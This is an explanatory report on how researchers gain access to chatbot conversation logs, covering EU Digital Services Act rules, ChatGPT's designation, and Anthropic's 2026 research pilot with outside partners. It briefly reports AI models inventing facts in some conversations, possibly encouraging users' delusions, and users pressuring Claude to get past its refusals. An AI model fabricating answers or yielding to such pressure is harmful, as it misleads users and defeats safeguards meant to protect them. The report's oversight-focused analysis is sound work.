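Dependence on companies may also affect which scientists become prominent. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the papers revealed such a tie to readers. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had ties to industry. Papers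 with ties received about twice as much attention as the others.

These ties don't prove that anyone's results were biased. Collaborating with a platform was often the only way to get its data, and a scientist with an old Google grant can still criticize Facebook. It is more troubling that industry ties were especially common in research on people who share misinformation and rare in research on how platforms work. Companies may have steered scientists towards studying users, or they may have supported scientists who already did. In either case, a policymaker who read only the leading journals would see relatively few papers by independent scientists.

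### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot company could withdraw access as suddenly as Twitter did. The risk is greatest for studies that follow the same users for many months. If access ended halfway through, the researchers might have a detailed record of how people started using the chatbot but no record of what happened to them afterward. A contract with a fixed term and a long notice period would help, as would keeping the study's data in a secure environment run by someone other than the company.

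Researchers would find it harder to tell whether a chatbot dataset was complete. Giglietto could compare his data with another Facebook report, and the TikTok researcher could count the videos on a public profile, but researchers can't browse other people's chats. Suppose a company shared a sample drawn only from users who let it train on their conversations, and forgot to mention this. The sample would include too few cautious users, who may also say less about their health, and an outsider would probably never notice. Researchers could ask some volunteers to download their own chat histories and have the company confirm that those histories were eligible for its sample. This would catch large omissions, though not every error.

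Chatbots also change often, so the break-glass problem could easily recur. Recording the model version with each conversation would help, but a company can change a chatbot's hidden instructions or safety filters without changing the model. If it tightened its suicide filter during a study, researchers might credit a new model with an improvement that the filter had caused. They would need a dated list of such changes. They would also need a description of all the data the company holds, so they would know what to ask for.

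The comparison with social media is weakest on privacy. CrowdTangle covered public posts, and several of Mimizuka and colleagues' interviewees reasonably thought that companies were demanding too much protection for data anyone could see. That complaint would be much less convincing about private chats. Researchers also depend more on chatbot companies, because they can't collect chats from public pages when a company refuses access.

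Chatbot companies can fairly point out that an academic, Kogan, collected Cambridge Analytica's data through his app, so working at a university doesn't guarantee that someone will handle data responsibly. But Kogan could pass the data on because he had his own copy, which a researcher in a secure environment would not have. The scandal also shows a risk for projects that collect chats from volunteers, who may share information about other people, as the people who took Kogan's quiz did about their friends.

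## Access as a legal right under EU law

For years, social media companies could cut off researchers' access to data whenever they liked. Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a national regulator now decides which researchers may study a large service's non-public data, and the company must provide it. ChatGPT comes under the same duty in January 2027, though it is not yet clear how many of its conversations the law covers.

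A company legally required to give researchers access can't end a study because it has a new owner or would rather sell the data. It also can't pick the researchers or their questions. Since every service above a certain size has the same duty, none is at a disadvantage for sharing data first. The law could also let outsiders check companies' own safety claims, because researchers may now be able to see the data behind them. The DSA makes large services assess the risks of their products, and Dr Marsh of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated systems, said companies had "continually asked us to trust that they have good data" on those risks.

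Requiring access by law has drawbacks. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), an essay that supports applying the DSA to chatbots, cites an estimate that complying costs a single large platform €260 million a year, though researcher access is presumably a small part of that. Legal access also gives the state control over who gets data. The essay warns that the European Commission, both a political body and the law's main enforcer, is exposed to pressure from the US government. The Commission doesn't decide individual requests for data, but a national regulator might also be nervous about approving a study that could embarrass an American company. Article 40 also does not require users' consent.

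### Who can apply, and to study what

Article 40 applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms or very large online search engines (VLOSEs). There are 28 designated services, and ChatGPT is the first generative AI service among them, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Article 40 therefore gives researchers no right to the logs of Claude, or of any other chatbot that isn't part of a designated service.

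Article 40 of the DSA, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, sets seven conditions for becoming a "vetted researcher". Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to keep the data safe. They must show that they need the data and the length of access they request. Their research must examine a "systemic risk" in the EU or a company's efforts to reduce one, and they must commit to publishing the results free of charge.

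OpenAI's EU business is established in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide requests for ChatGPT data. Its *Article 40 DSA* explains that a research organisation need not be a university. A campaign group can qualify if it does scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission. A journalist may apply, but needs an affiliation with such an organisation to succeed.

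Disclosing a commercial interest does not exempt an applicant from the independence rule. This could be a problem for scientists such as the Stanford team that studied delusional conversations, who accepted money and computing credits from OpenAI. They would have to declare that they had no commercial interests relevant to the project, and the regulator would have to judge whether OpenAI's support for one study compromised their independence in the next.

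The DSA's systemic risks, as summarised in the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, serious harm to people's physical or mental well-being, and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and children. A chatbot's tendency to give thousands of patients the same wrong answer about warfarin would plausibly be a systemic risk, but a single wrong answer would not. A linguist who wanted ChatGPT's logs to study how slang spreads would probably have no right to them.

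### From application to data

AlgorithmWatch tried to use Article 40 on 17 February 2024, the day it was supposed to take effect. It wanted data on how people used chatbots before that June's European Parliament elections. But the Commission had not yet adopted the delegated act, which contains the detailed rules regulators needed to process requests. The act came into force on 29 October 2025, 16 months after the elections.

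The European Commission's delegated act, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), requires researchers to apply through an online portal. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the regulator that applies the DSA there. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or in the country where the company is established. If they apply in their own country, the coordinator there makes an initial assessment and forwards the file, but the coordinator in the company's country always makes the final decision. A team that wants to compare several services must file a separate application for each.

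Applicants explain what data they want, why they need it, the risks and how they would prevent them. For personal data, they must also name a legal ground under the GDPR. The delegated act points them to grounds such as public interest and scientific research instead of consent. It also treats a request for data as a legal obligation on the company, including when the data concerns health. A company could still dispute the safeguards, but it could hardly claim that the GDPR forbids it to comply.

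The coordinator has 80 working days to decide. It can take longer if it explains the delay and sets a new date. If it approves the application, it sends the company a "reasoned request", a formal demand for the data on the researcher's behalf. The request states when access must begin and end, and how the company must provide it. The coordinator also publishes an overview, so other scientists can see what data researchers have requested.

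Academics on Meta's 2020 election project could ask only for data they knew existed. The delegated act's requirement that each company publish a catalogue of the data it holds is meant to solve this. The catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may request data that isn't in it. Once a request succeeds, the company must also provide any documentation needed to understand the data, such as codebooks and changelogs.

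The coordinator also decides how researchers will access the data. It can tell the company to send them a copy, or to put the data in a secure research environment run by the company or a third party. The environment's operator must give each researcher a personal login, keep records of access and supply enough computing power for the study. The company may suggest arrangements but can't impose them, and it may not restrict the researchers' use of standard software unless the request allows it. For transcripts of private conversations, a coordinator would almost certainly require a secure environment.

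Vetted researchers may not use the data for another project or show it to anyone outside the approved team, including journal reviewers. According to Coimisiún na Meán, a doctoral student who joins midway needs a new application, as does a team that wants more time. These rules protect users but make mistakes harder to catch. A scientist who suspected that ChatGPT data was incomplete, as Facebook's was, might have to wait months to look at it.

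Researchers must publish their results within a reasonable time, without violating users' data protection rights. Article 40 gives the company no right to approve the paper. But a coordinator can make a confidentiality agreement a condition of access, and the wording of that agreement would matter a great deal to a team whose findings embarrassed the company.

### What a company can object to

A company has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change a request. It may ask only if it doesn't have the data, or if providing access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or different data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

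When a company cites security or trade secrets, the coordinator must consider whether the company has backed up its claim, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the planned safeguards already prevent it. The European Commission states in the delegated act's introduction that commercial considerations are a reason to change how access is given, not to refuse it automatically. A company worried about distillation could therefore ask for tighter security but would struggle to justify refusing access on that ground.

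The claim that data isn't available could be harder to overcome. The delegated act gives encryption as an example of a valid technical obstacle. If OpenAI made chats unreadable even to itself, as Meta did on WhatsApp, Article 40 would not help researchers study them. The article also doesn't require companies to keep conversations for future research.

The coordinator has to weigh users' privacy before sending the request, and may consult the data protection authority. Privacy isn't one of the two reasons a company can give for objecting, so a company can't use it as an excuse to resist every request, but users depend heavily on the coordinator's judgement.

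If the company still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, which it must pay for. The coordinator can decline to take part. If it agrees, the two sides have 20 working days from the company's request to choose a mediator and begin, and the talks can last up to 40 more. If the talks fail, the coordinator's decision stands. Either side can go to court at any point.

### The right to public data

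Article 40(12) gives researchers a separate right to data that anyone can see on a designated service. They apply directly to the company, with no vetting by a regulator, and don't have to belong to a research organisation. They must still be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and use it only to study systemic risks.

Most disputes so far have been about this right. KiprInform's *German appeals court orders X to share Hungary election data* (2026) reported that in February 2026 a Berlin appeals court ordered X to provide public data on posts about Hungary's April election, such as how many people they reached. Democracy Reporting International, a nonprofit, was one of the two plaintiffs. Tech Policy Press' *How researchers won a legal fight to access X's data* explains that the ruling treats Article 40(12) as a right that researchers can enforce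 themselves in the courts of the country where they are based.

This right won't help researchers much in studying ChatGPT conversations, because nearly all of the conversations are private. It could still help them study custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and can publish in a searchable directory. A psychologist could use it to examine custom GPTs presented as therapists, but not users' conversations with them.

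It is also unclear whether the Berlin ruling would help a vetted researcher. Under Article 40(12) a researcher deals directly with the company, but for non-public data the regulator makes the request. If OpenAI ignored that request, the researcher might have to rely on the authorities to enforce it.

### Whether the law covers ordinary chat

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). It relied on OpenAI's figure, published in April, of about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU. The feature had 120.4 million users in the six months to September 2025, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

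By January 2027, OpenAI must assess the risks of its service and take steps to reduce them, submit to independent audits, and open its data to vetted researchers. It also has to publish an archive of the ads it shows. It can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules.

All the published user figures are for search. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and returns results in any format. ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web, but it can also answer from its training. Someone who writes "I can't see the point of going on" probably won't trigger a web search. If the law covers only search, researchers could lose access to the conversations they most want to study.

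Drawing on reporting by Politico, *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) takes the narrow view of the DSA's scope. The DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for, even though misinformation could appear in that discussion too.

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* does not settle whether the designation covers ChatGPT's chat function as well as its search function. It describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". The word "including" suggests that the Commission designated the whole product, of which search is one part. But the statement also says that the Commission can examine the functions behind the service and, "where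 applicable, any related system", without specifying whether chat is such a system. It lists users' mental well-being among the risks that OpenAI must assess, but this is weak evidence that chat is covered, because the same list applies to Reddit and Roblox.

The DSA requires a company to assess risks from the design or functioning of its service "and its related systems", and vetted researchers may request data to study the same risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating chat as a related system, in which case researchers could request chat logs even if chat is not itself a search engine. The two lawyers add that the way a company trains and designs a general-purpose model affects the search answers built on it, so researchers could examine much of ChatGPT even if the argument about chat fails.

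They also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service. This precedent could support either side. It shows that the Commission can designate a product by name without separating its functions, but OpenAI could use it to argue that chats are like Snapchat messages, a private feature attached to a public one. The comparison is not very convincing, because Snapchat only delivers messages its users write to each other, whereas ChatGPT writes half of every conversation.

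Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) go further in *Between search and platform*. They argue that ChatGPT does the same job as a search engine even when it answers without searching, since people use it to find information either way. They cite a finding that it uses search for 46% of queries. Because ChatGPT runs searches automatically, they would count all its users towards the 45 million user threshold. Their argument works well for factual questions, such as the name of a capital city, but seems weaker when users aren't looking for information, such as when they talk to ChatGPT about a divorce.

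Separating the two functions also creates a practical problem. Suppose a user exchanges 40 messages with ChatGPT about feeling watched by his neighbours, and the chatbot searches the web for three of its replies. A researcher who received only those three replies could not tell whether the chatbot had calmed him down or encouraged his suspicion. The researcher would need the full conversation to understand even the part that the law clearly covers.

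For these reasons the broad reading seems better, at least for conversations that include a search. But OpenAI has an interest in the narrow reading, and a court may have to decide. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and chat are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave a gap in the rules.

Even if the law covers chat, OpenAI could argue that "data" does not include the text of conversations, though that argument would probably fail. The delegated act does not define the word. Its examples come mostly from social media and online shopping, such as users' networks, the posts they have seen, the results of feature tests, and moderation records, and do not include prompts or replies. But the Commission describes these as current examples that may change, and Coimisiún na Meán advises that researchers may request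 any type of data if they meet the conditions. OpenAI would have a better chance of persuading the regulator that counts or labels would be enough for a particular study.

### A request for conversations about self-harm

Suppose a psychiatrist at a university hospital in Hamburg wants to know whether ChatGPT keeps directing suicidal users to help as a conversation gets longer, and how often OpenAI's software fails to detect that a user is suicidal. She asks for 5,000 conversations that the software flagged for self-harm and 20,000 that it did not, all from users in the EU. She also asks for the safety scores, the model version, a record of whether ChatGPT searched the web, and a list of changes to the safety filter.

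She applies through the German coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, which makes an initial assessment and sends the file to Ireland. Her subject qualifies because serious harm to mental well-being is on the DSA's list. She still has to explain why she can't use data from elsewhere, and could answer that neither donated chats nor simulated users would show how often the software misses a real person in danger.

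The Irish regulator may object to the 20,000 unflagged conversations because nearly all of them will have nothing to do with suicide. But the researcher needs a large sample because missed cases are rare. If the software missed one in every 2,000 conversations, a sample of 20,000 would contain about ten missed cases. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, and she might wrongly conclude that the software missed nobody. As a compromise, she could propose that a different model screen the 20,000 inside the secure environment and that clinicians read only the few hundred it marks. This would expose far fewer people, but she would miss any case that both models overlooked.

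OpenAI could say that some of the conversations no longer exist. It could also argue that exact safety scores would help attackers, and propose giving the researcher only "low", "medium" or "high", which she could probably accept. A claim that the law does not cover chat at all is not one of the two permitted reasons for changing a request, so OpenAI would probably have to make that argument in court.

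If she applied on 1 February 2027 and everyone used all the time allowed, the process would take almost eight months. The dates below do not account for public holidays or any extension of the regulator's deadline.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Irish regulator sends OpenAI the request | 80 working days | 24 May |
| OpenAI asks for changes | 15 days | 8 June |
| Regulator decides on the changes | 15 days | 23 June |
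| OpenAI asks for mediation | 5 working days | 30 June |
| Mediation begins | 20 working days | 28 July |
| Mediation ends | 40 working days | 22 September |

In the meantime, some evidence would disappear as users deleted their chats. People may be especially likely to delete a conversation about suicide, so the remaining ones could give a misleading picture. The psychiatrist could reduce this problem by asking for conversations that take place after the request is approved, with OpenAI copying a random sample into the secure environment each week. But this would keep copies of some conversations after users had deleted them, so the regulator might reasonably refuse.

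### The first year of vetted access

National regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission. That is about seven a month for the whole EU. Researchers may have been waiting to see how the first requests fared. Regulators have 80 working days to decide each application, so decisions on those that arrived after late January were not yet due.

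One of the earliest applications came from AlgorithmWatch, in the first week. It wanted to study the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, as it explains in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* It asked how many people still click through to websites and how many stop at the summary. If most people stop there, news sites could lose the visitors they depend on. The summaries can also be wrong, and in September 2025 AlgorithmWatch saw several that said Olaf Scholz was still Germany's chancellor.

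AlgorithmWatch applied to the German coordinator and, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, was using its vetted access for the study by September 2026. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to study generative AI, but AlgorithmWatch requested figures on what people click, which are much less sensitive than transcripts. The case does not show how a regulator would treat a request to read people's conversations.

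Regulators may also struggle to keep up. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides requests for every large service established there. It expects so many applications that its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to apply in their own countries. This spreads out the early work but leaves the final decision in Ireland. A request for ChatGPT transcripts would require the Irish regulator to judge psychiatric research methods, computer security and trade secrets. It can consult independent experts, though this would not extend the deadline by itself. By contrast, when the system opened, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (2025) described the German regulator as "well prepared" to review applications.

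The Commission has fined one company for obstructing researchers, in a case that concerned only public data. In July 2024 it reached a preliminary finding that X was failing to give researchers such data, and in December 2025 it fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches. It also gave X 90 working days to submit an action plan for fixing its researcher access and advertising archive. In October 2025 the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok. AliExpress avoided a fine by making binding commitments, some of which concerned researcher access.

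The fine shows that the Commission is willing to act, but it came 17 months after the preliminary finding. Verfassungsblog puts the usual length of a DSA investigation at 18 to 24 months. A doctoral student whose funding lasts three years can't easily wait that long. A company might therefore prevent a particular study by refusing the data and accepting a fine later, unless a court intervened sooner.

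### Proposals in Britain and the United States

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create a similar right through regulations requiring online services to give researchers information for studies of online safety. Ministers must still write those regulations, and until they take effect, a British scientist can't use the Act to demand anything from a chatbot company. Researchers would also face the same problem as under the DSA, because Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for search engines and for services where users share content with each other.

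In the United States, senators introduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in 2021 and again in 2023. It would have required platforms to supply data for research proposals that the National Science Foundation approved. Neither version became law. The 2023 bill defined a platform as a service that people use mainly to see and respond to content made by other users, so it probably would not have covered private conversations with a chatbot. A future bill would have to name chatbots explicitly to cover them.

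Some American laws require reports instead. California's companion chatbot law requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they have referred users to crisis services. Officials will be able to see whether referrals rise or fall, but nobody outside the company will know how many suicidal users were not referred, and the law gives researchers no right to read the conversations to find out.

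## Access through analysis the company runs for researchers

A company can also let outside researchers study its logs without showing them the conversations. The researchers write the questions, the company analyzes a large sample of conversations to answer them, and the researchers receive counts and short descriptions. This needs no new law, and it can cover chatbots such as Claude that Article 40 does not. Anthropic tried it in 2026 with three outside groups.

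Users are safer when the company runs the analysis than with most other kinds of access, because the logs stay on its servers and no researcher reads a transcript. The company also takes less risk, since a table of percentages would be little use to a rival training a model. The analysis can also cover far more conversations than people could read. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Clio* that Anthropic's tool could analyse 100,000 conversations for $48.81. They also point out that human review can expose reviewers to distressing material.

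In return, the researchers have to trust the company about nearly everything that happens before the results reach them.

### How Anthropic Insights works

A pharmacist who has seen mistakes like the one in the warfarin example might want to know whether Claude asks people what other medicines they take before it recommends a painkiller.

Anthropic first draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period. An analyst can narrow the sample by searching for keywords or by having a model pick out relevant conversations, as Anthropic did before the 2024 US election to find conversations about politics and voting. The pharmacist's subject is common, so she uses a random sample of 250,000 conversations without narrowing it.

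Claude then answers her questions, which Anthropic calls "facets", about every conversation in the sample. The first question screens for conversations in which the user asks which painkiller to take. For those, Claude then answers a multiple-choice question about whether it had asked the user about other medicines in that conversation. The options are that it had, that it hadn't, that the user had already listed them, or that the conversation doesn't make this clear. The wording matters a great deal because nobody will be there to explain to Claude what she meant. In the Stanford study described below, the instructions for classifying a task define each possible answer, give examples, and require Claude to write out its reasoning before it chooses.

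She also asks an open-ended question about why the user wanted the painkiller. Claude answers in one sentence and leaves out private details. For example, if a user names the dentist who took out their wisdom tooth on Tuesday, Claude writes "the user wants relief from pain after dental surgery".

The tool can count the multiple-choice answers, but it has to sort the open-ended ones into groups. A second model turns each sentence into a long list of numbers that represents a position, with sentences of similar meaning close together. A standard method called k-means then divides the sentences into a chosen number of groups, *k*. It places *k* centres, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its sentences, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The aim is to minimise the sum of the squared distances between sentences and their centres.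 There is no single correct *k*, and toothache and jaw pain might end up as one group or two depending on the number chosen.

Claude reads a sample of the sentences in each group, but not the conversations themselves, and writes a title and a short description for the group. If there are hundreds of groups, it also arranges them under broader headings. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, or merges it with others. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of the tool's privacy protections, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

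The pharmacist might learn that 1,800 of the 250,000 conversations were about choosing a painkiller, and that Claude asked about other medicines in 540 of them and failed to ask in 900. The tool can also combine the answers to two questions, so she might see that Claude asked about other medicines less often in conversations about dental pain than in those about back pain. But if only 12 of the users were taking blood thinners, they would be too few to form their own group. She also couldn't find out whether Claude had counted "Are you allergic to anything?" as a question about other medicines.

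Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94% in the right category. They also checked Claude's summaries of 200 real conversations by hand and judged 96% of them accurate. Both tests were about topics, but the pharmacist wants Claude to judge its own conduct, and Anthropic warns against citing the published accuracy figures for such questions.

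### How the 2026 pilot worked

In February 2026, Anthropic began working with three partners: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It published the first results on 26 August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). The accompanying *Appendix* (2026) gives the terms. Anthropic chose the partners for expertise it lacked, but also because it already knew them and trusted them to tolerate a programme that was still rough.

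Each group proposed a study and drafted its questions. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped adapt these for the tool and checked for legal risks. The team says it did not steer anyone away from results that might reflect badly on the company.

The groups then tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models, where they could read the text and see whether Claude had answered sensibly. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks using real Claude data, but outsiders couldn't because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat users also write more casually and creatively than Claude users, and some questions that worked well on WildChat later produced misleading categories.

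After a final round of revisions and a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran each study on a separate random sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, over a period that included a new model's release so that it could compare use before and after.

All the users had Free, Pro or Max accounts. Anthropic excluded its business plans and people who used Claude through its developer interface. METR's sample came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, but Anthropic mentions no such condition for the other two samples. According to Tamkin and colleagues, the company's privacy policy lets it analyse conversations in aggregated and anonymised form, so it does not need each user's permission. The Latin teacher with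 the drinking problem could therefore have been in the Stanford sample without knowing it, though only as part of a percentage.

The contracts let Anthropic review the work for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its confidential information, and accuracy. Otherwise the partners could publish what they liked. Anthropic paid for all the runs on Claude data and, where necessary, for the trial runs.

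Anthropic's staff read every group's description before sending out the results. They redacted or removed a small share and told the partners why.

| Partner | Conversations studied | Groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question whose results Anthropic withheld entirely, because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

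The partners had about 60 days to analyse their results and send Anthropic a draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to their descriptions of the tool. It has also published the results exactly as the partners received them, so anyone can reanalyse them.

### What the three groups found

Stanford's full paper, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. The researchers had Claude sort tasks into four levels by how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage a mistake could do. The lowest level, "ephemeral", covers things like personal notes and made up 20% of the tasks. Another 24% were "operational", 44% were "consequential", and 12% were "high stakes", such as a contract that creates legal liability.

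Anthropic's summary overstated the result when it said that over half of Claude conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. About a third of the conversations contained no task that Claude could rate, so the top two levels account for about 37% of all conversations, not 56%. A separate question in the study identified high-stakes tasks in 7.8% of all conversations, which is consistent with the 12% at the top level applying only to the two-thirds with a task. "Consequential" also covers a lot of ordinary office work, including a carefully worded email to a client. Legal and financial questions were the most serious, with about 24% at the top level.

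In 72% of conversations the user led and Claude assisted, while in about 18% Claude did most or all of the work. People left more to Claude when they wanted a slide deck than when they asked about their health. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were also longer, averaging 12.4 turns compared with 6.5 for ephemeral tasks, and people were less likely to use an answer unchanged when more depended on it.

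The findings on "friction" come closest to studying failure. Shao and colleagues use the word for anything that slows a user down, from a vague request to a false answer, and Claude found it in 49.7% of conversations. The user alone caused 19.4% of these cases and the model alone 38.6%. In the other 42% both contributed, typically because the user left something out and the model guessed wrong. In nearly four-fifths of the conversations with friction, the user tried to fix the problem.

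Invented facts caused 8.3% of the friction, or about 4% of all conversations. The true rate of invention is probably higher, because a user who believed a false answer may have carried on without friction.

The other two groups were still writing up their work when Anthropic described it in August, so their results are preliminary. Oxford is studying how people feel while they use Claude. Users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. Their mix of absorption, frustration and enjoyment was similar to that found in a separate study of everyday internet browsing. These are correlations, and Claude judged both its replies and the users' reactions. Reading a friendly reply might lead it to rate the user as happier, which would produce a correlation even if Claude's warmth had no relation to how users felt.

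METR is studying how much time AI saves programmers, and its early results suggest that newer models save more than older ones. For each task, METR divided Claude's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI by how long it took with Claude. If the estimate is six hours and the task took two, the programmer worked three times as fast. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which tested a similar method earlier, took this ratio from Anthropic's research.

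METR checked the guesses against known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. This is encouraging, but the guesses could still be far off. If every guess were twice the true time, the correlation would be perfect, but every estimate of time saved would be doubled. Such an error matters less when comparing old and new models, because it would inflate both figures, provided that people gave the models similar tasks.

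### How independent the studies were

The partners had more freedom than scientists usually get with company data. They chose their own questions. The Stanford paper's five authors all work at Stanford, whereas Meta's election studies had company researchers working alongside the academics. A Stanford institute supported the paper with a grant. Anthropic says it welcomed the overlap between METR's project and its own economic research because outsiders could draw a different conclusion from similar data.

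Anthropic picked partners it already knew, ran and paid for the computation, and decided which results to hand over. There is no sign that it abused this control. But the pilot was an easy test, since none of the three groups set out to measure how often Claude gives dangerous advice or encourages a delusion. A harder test would be a study counting such failures, run by a psychiatrist with no ties to the company. The right to review a paper for accuracy could also cause trouble in such a study, because a company that disliked a finding could call it inaccurate. A contract that named someone outside the company to settle the dispute would help.

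Anthropic also decides what the tool can do. In 2024 the tool did not support analysis by geography. By 2026 Stanford researchers could compare users in 19 countries, and they found that people in countries better prepared for AI were more likely to ask Claude to explain things. The company could presumably remove a feature as easily as it added this one.

Outsiders can redo the arithmetic from the published results, as with the 37% above, and can try Stanford's published questions on WildChat. But nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the sample was random, that the redactions were justified, or that Claude answered the questions correctly.

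Even the partners can't be sure what data they were given, because accounts of what Anthropic removed differ. Anthropic says it shared most groups describing misuse and held back only those that explained how users had got round its safeguards. Shao and colleagues write that Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the total. If so, the Stanford data would contain hardly any misuse. But the results include a group of users who pressured Claude to get past its refusals, which fits Anthropic's account better.

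The accuracy of Claude's answers is the more serious problem. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten WildChat conversations, which they labelled by hand. At first the model agreed with them only 56% of the time, so they rewrote the instructions until it agreed on all ten. With so few conversations, a question that Claude gets right three-quarters of the time would still score ten out of ten about once in 18 attempts, and more often if the researchers keep adjusting the wording to suit those ten.

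Shao and colleagues then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers varied. They measured the variation with normalised entropy, *H*/log *K*, where *H* is the entropy of the answers and *K* is the number of categories. It is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all the labels are equally common. The question about how much was at stake scored 0.75, so Claude was distinguishing between conversations, though not necessarily correctly. The researchers acknowledge that they could not check the labels against real Claude conversations.

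Anthropic could fix much of this by letting a few outsiders read a random 500 conversations on its own systems, label them without seeing Claude's labels, and publish how often they agreed with Claude. For a simple question, 500 conversations would be enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about four percentage points. Anthropic did ask a team at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the results, but it has described no similar outside test of the labels. The proposed test would let strangers read 500 people's conversations, though Anthropic could ask those people for permission first.

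### OpenAI's earlier studies with academics

OpenAI published two studies of ChatGPT use with outside academics in 2025, though Anthropic believes its own later pilot was the first of its kind.

Four researchers from OpenAI and seven from the MIT Media Lab worked together on *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They built 25 automated classifiers to look for signs of emotional involvement in conversations. The first five checked for broad signs, such as whether the user seemed lonely or dependent on the chatbot. If one of these gave a positive result, narrower classifiers checked for specific signs, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. The software made about 36 million classifications of more than 3 million conversations, and nobody on the team read the conversations.

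OpenAI kept the labels linked to internal account numbers, so the team could follow about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and compare people's survey answers with how they talked to the chatbot. The team found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, which an average over all users would not have shown. Anthropic's partners could not have done the same analysis, because each study used a single sample and the programme does not follow people over time.

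The team also ran a 28-day randomised trial with 981 people. Heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence both in the trial and among ordinary users. Finding the link in both makes it more convincing, though it may arise because people who are already becoming dependent use the chatbot more.

The other study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, appeared in September 2025. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI, and the others included David Deming, an economist at Harvard. Here too, software classified the messages so that the researchers did not have to read them. The study found that the share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% in about a year.

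Anthropic's claim holds in this comparison if "independent" means that outsiders chose the questions and wrote the conclusions. OpenAI employees were the primary authors on the first study and the majority of authors on the second. A companion paper on the randomised trial had an MIT researcher as its first author, but its conversations came from people who had signed up for the experiment, not from ordinary users' logs. None of these studies, including Anthropic's, qualifies if "independent" means that outsiders could run the analysis themselves or check it against the conversations.

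Anthropic found that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, much of it spent reviewing questions and results by hand. A programme with 50 partners would need either many more reviewers or less careful review. Anthropic has not yet decided how far to expand the pilot, but it has invited other researchers to say what they would like to study.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both said they would welcome outside evaluators into their companies with the same access as an employee. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of watchdog groups that includes METR, replied with a letter listing its conditions, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). The Forum wants evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and offices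 as the company's own assessors, and to be able to go to the board and publish what they find without retaliation. It also wants each company to take in evaluators with different specialities. Dozens of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

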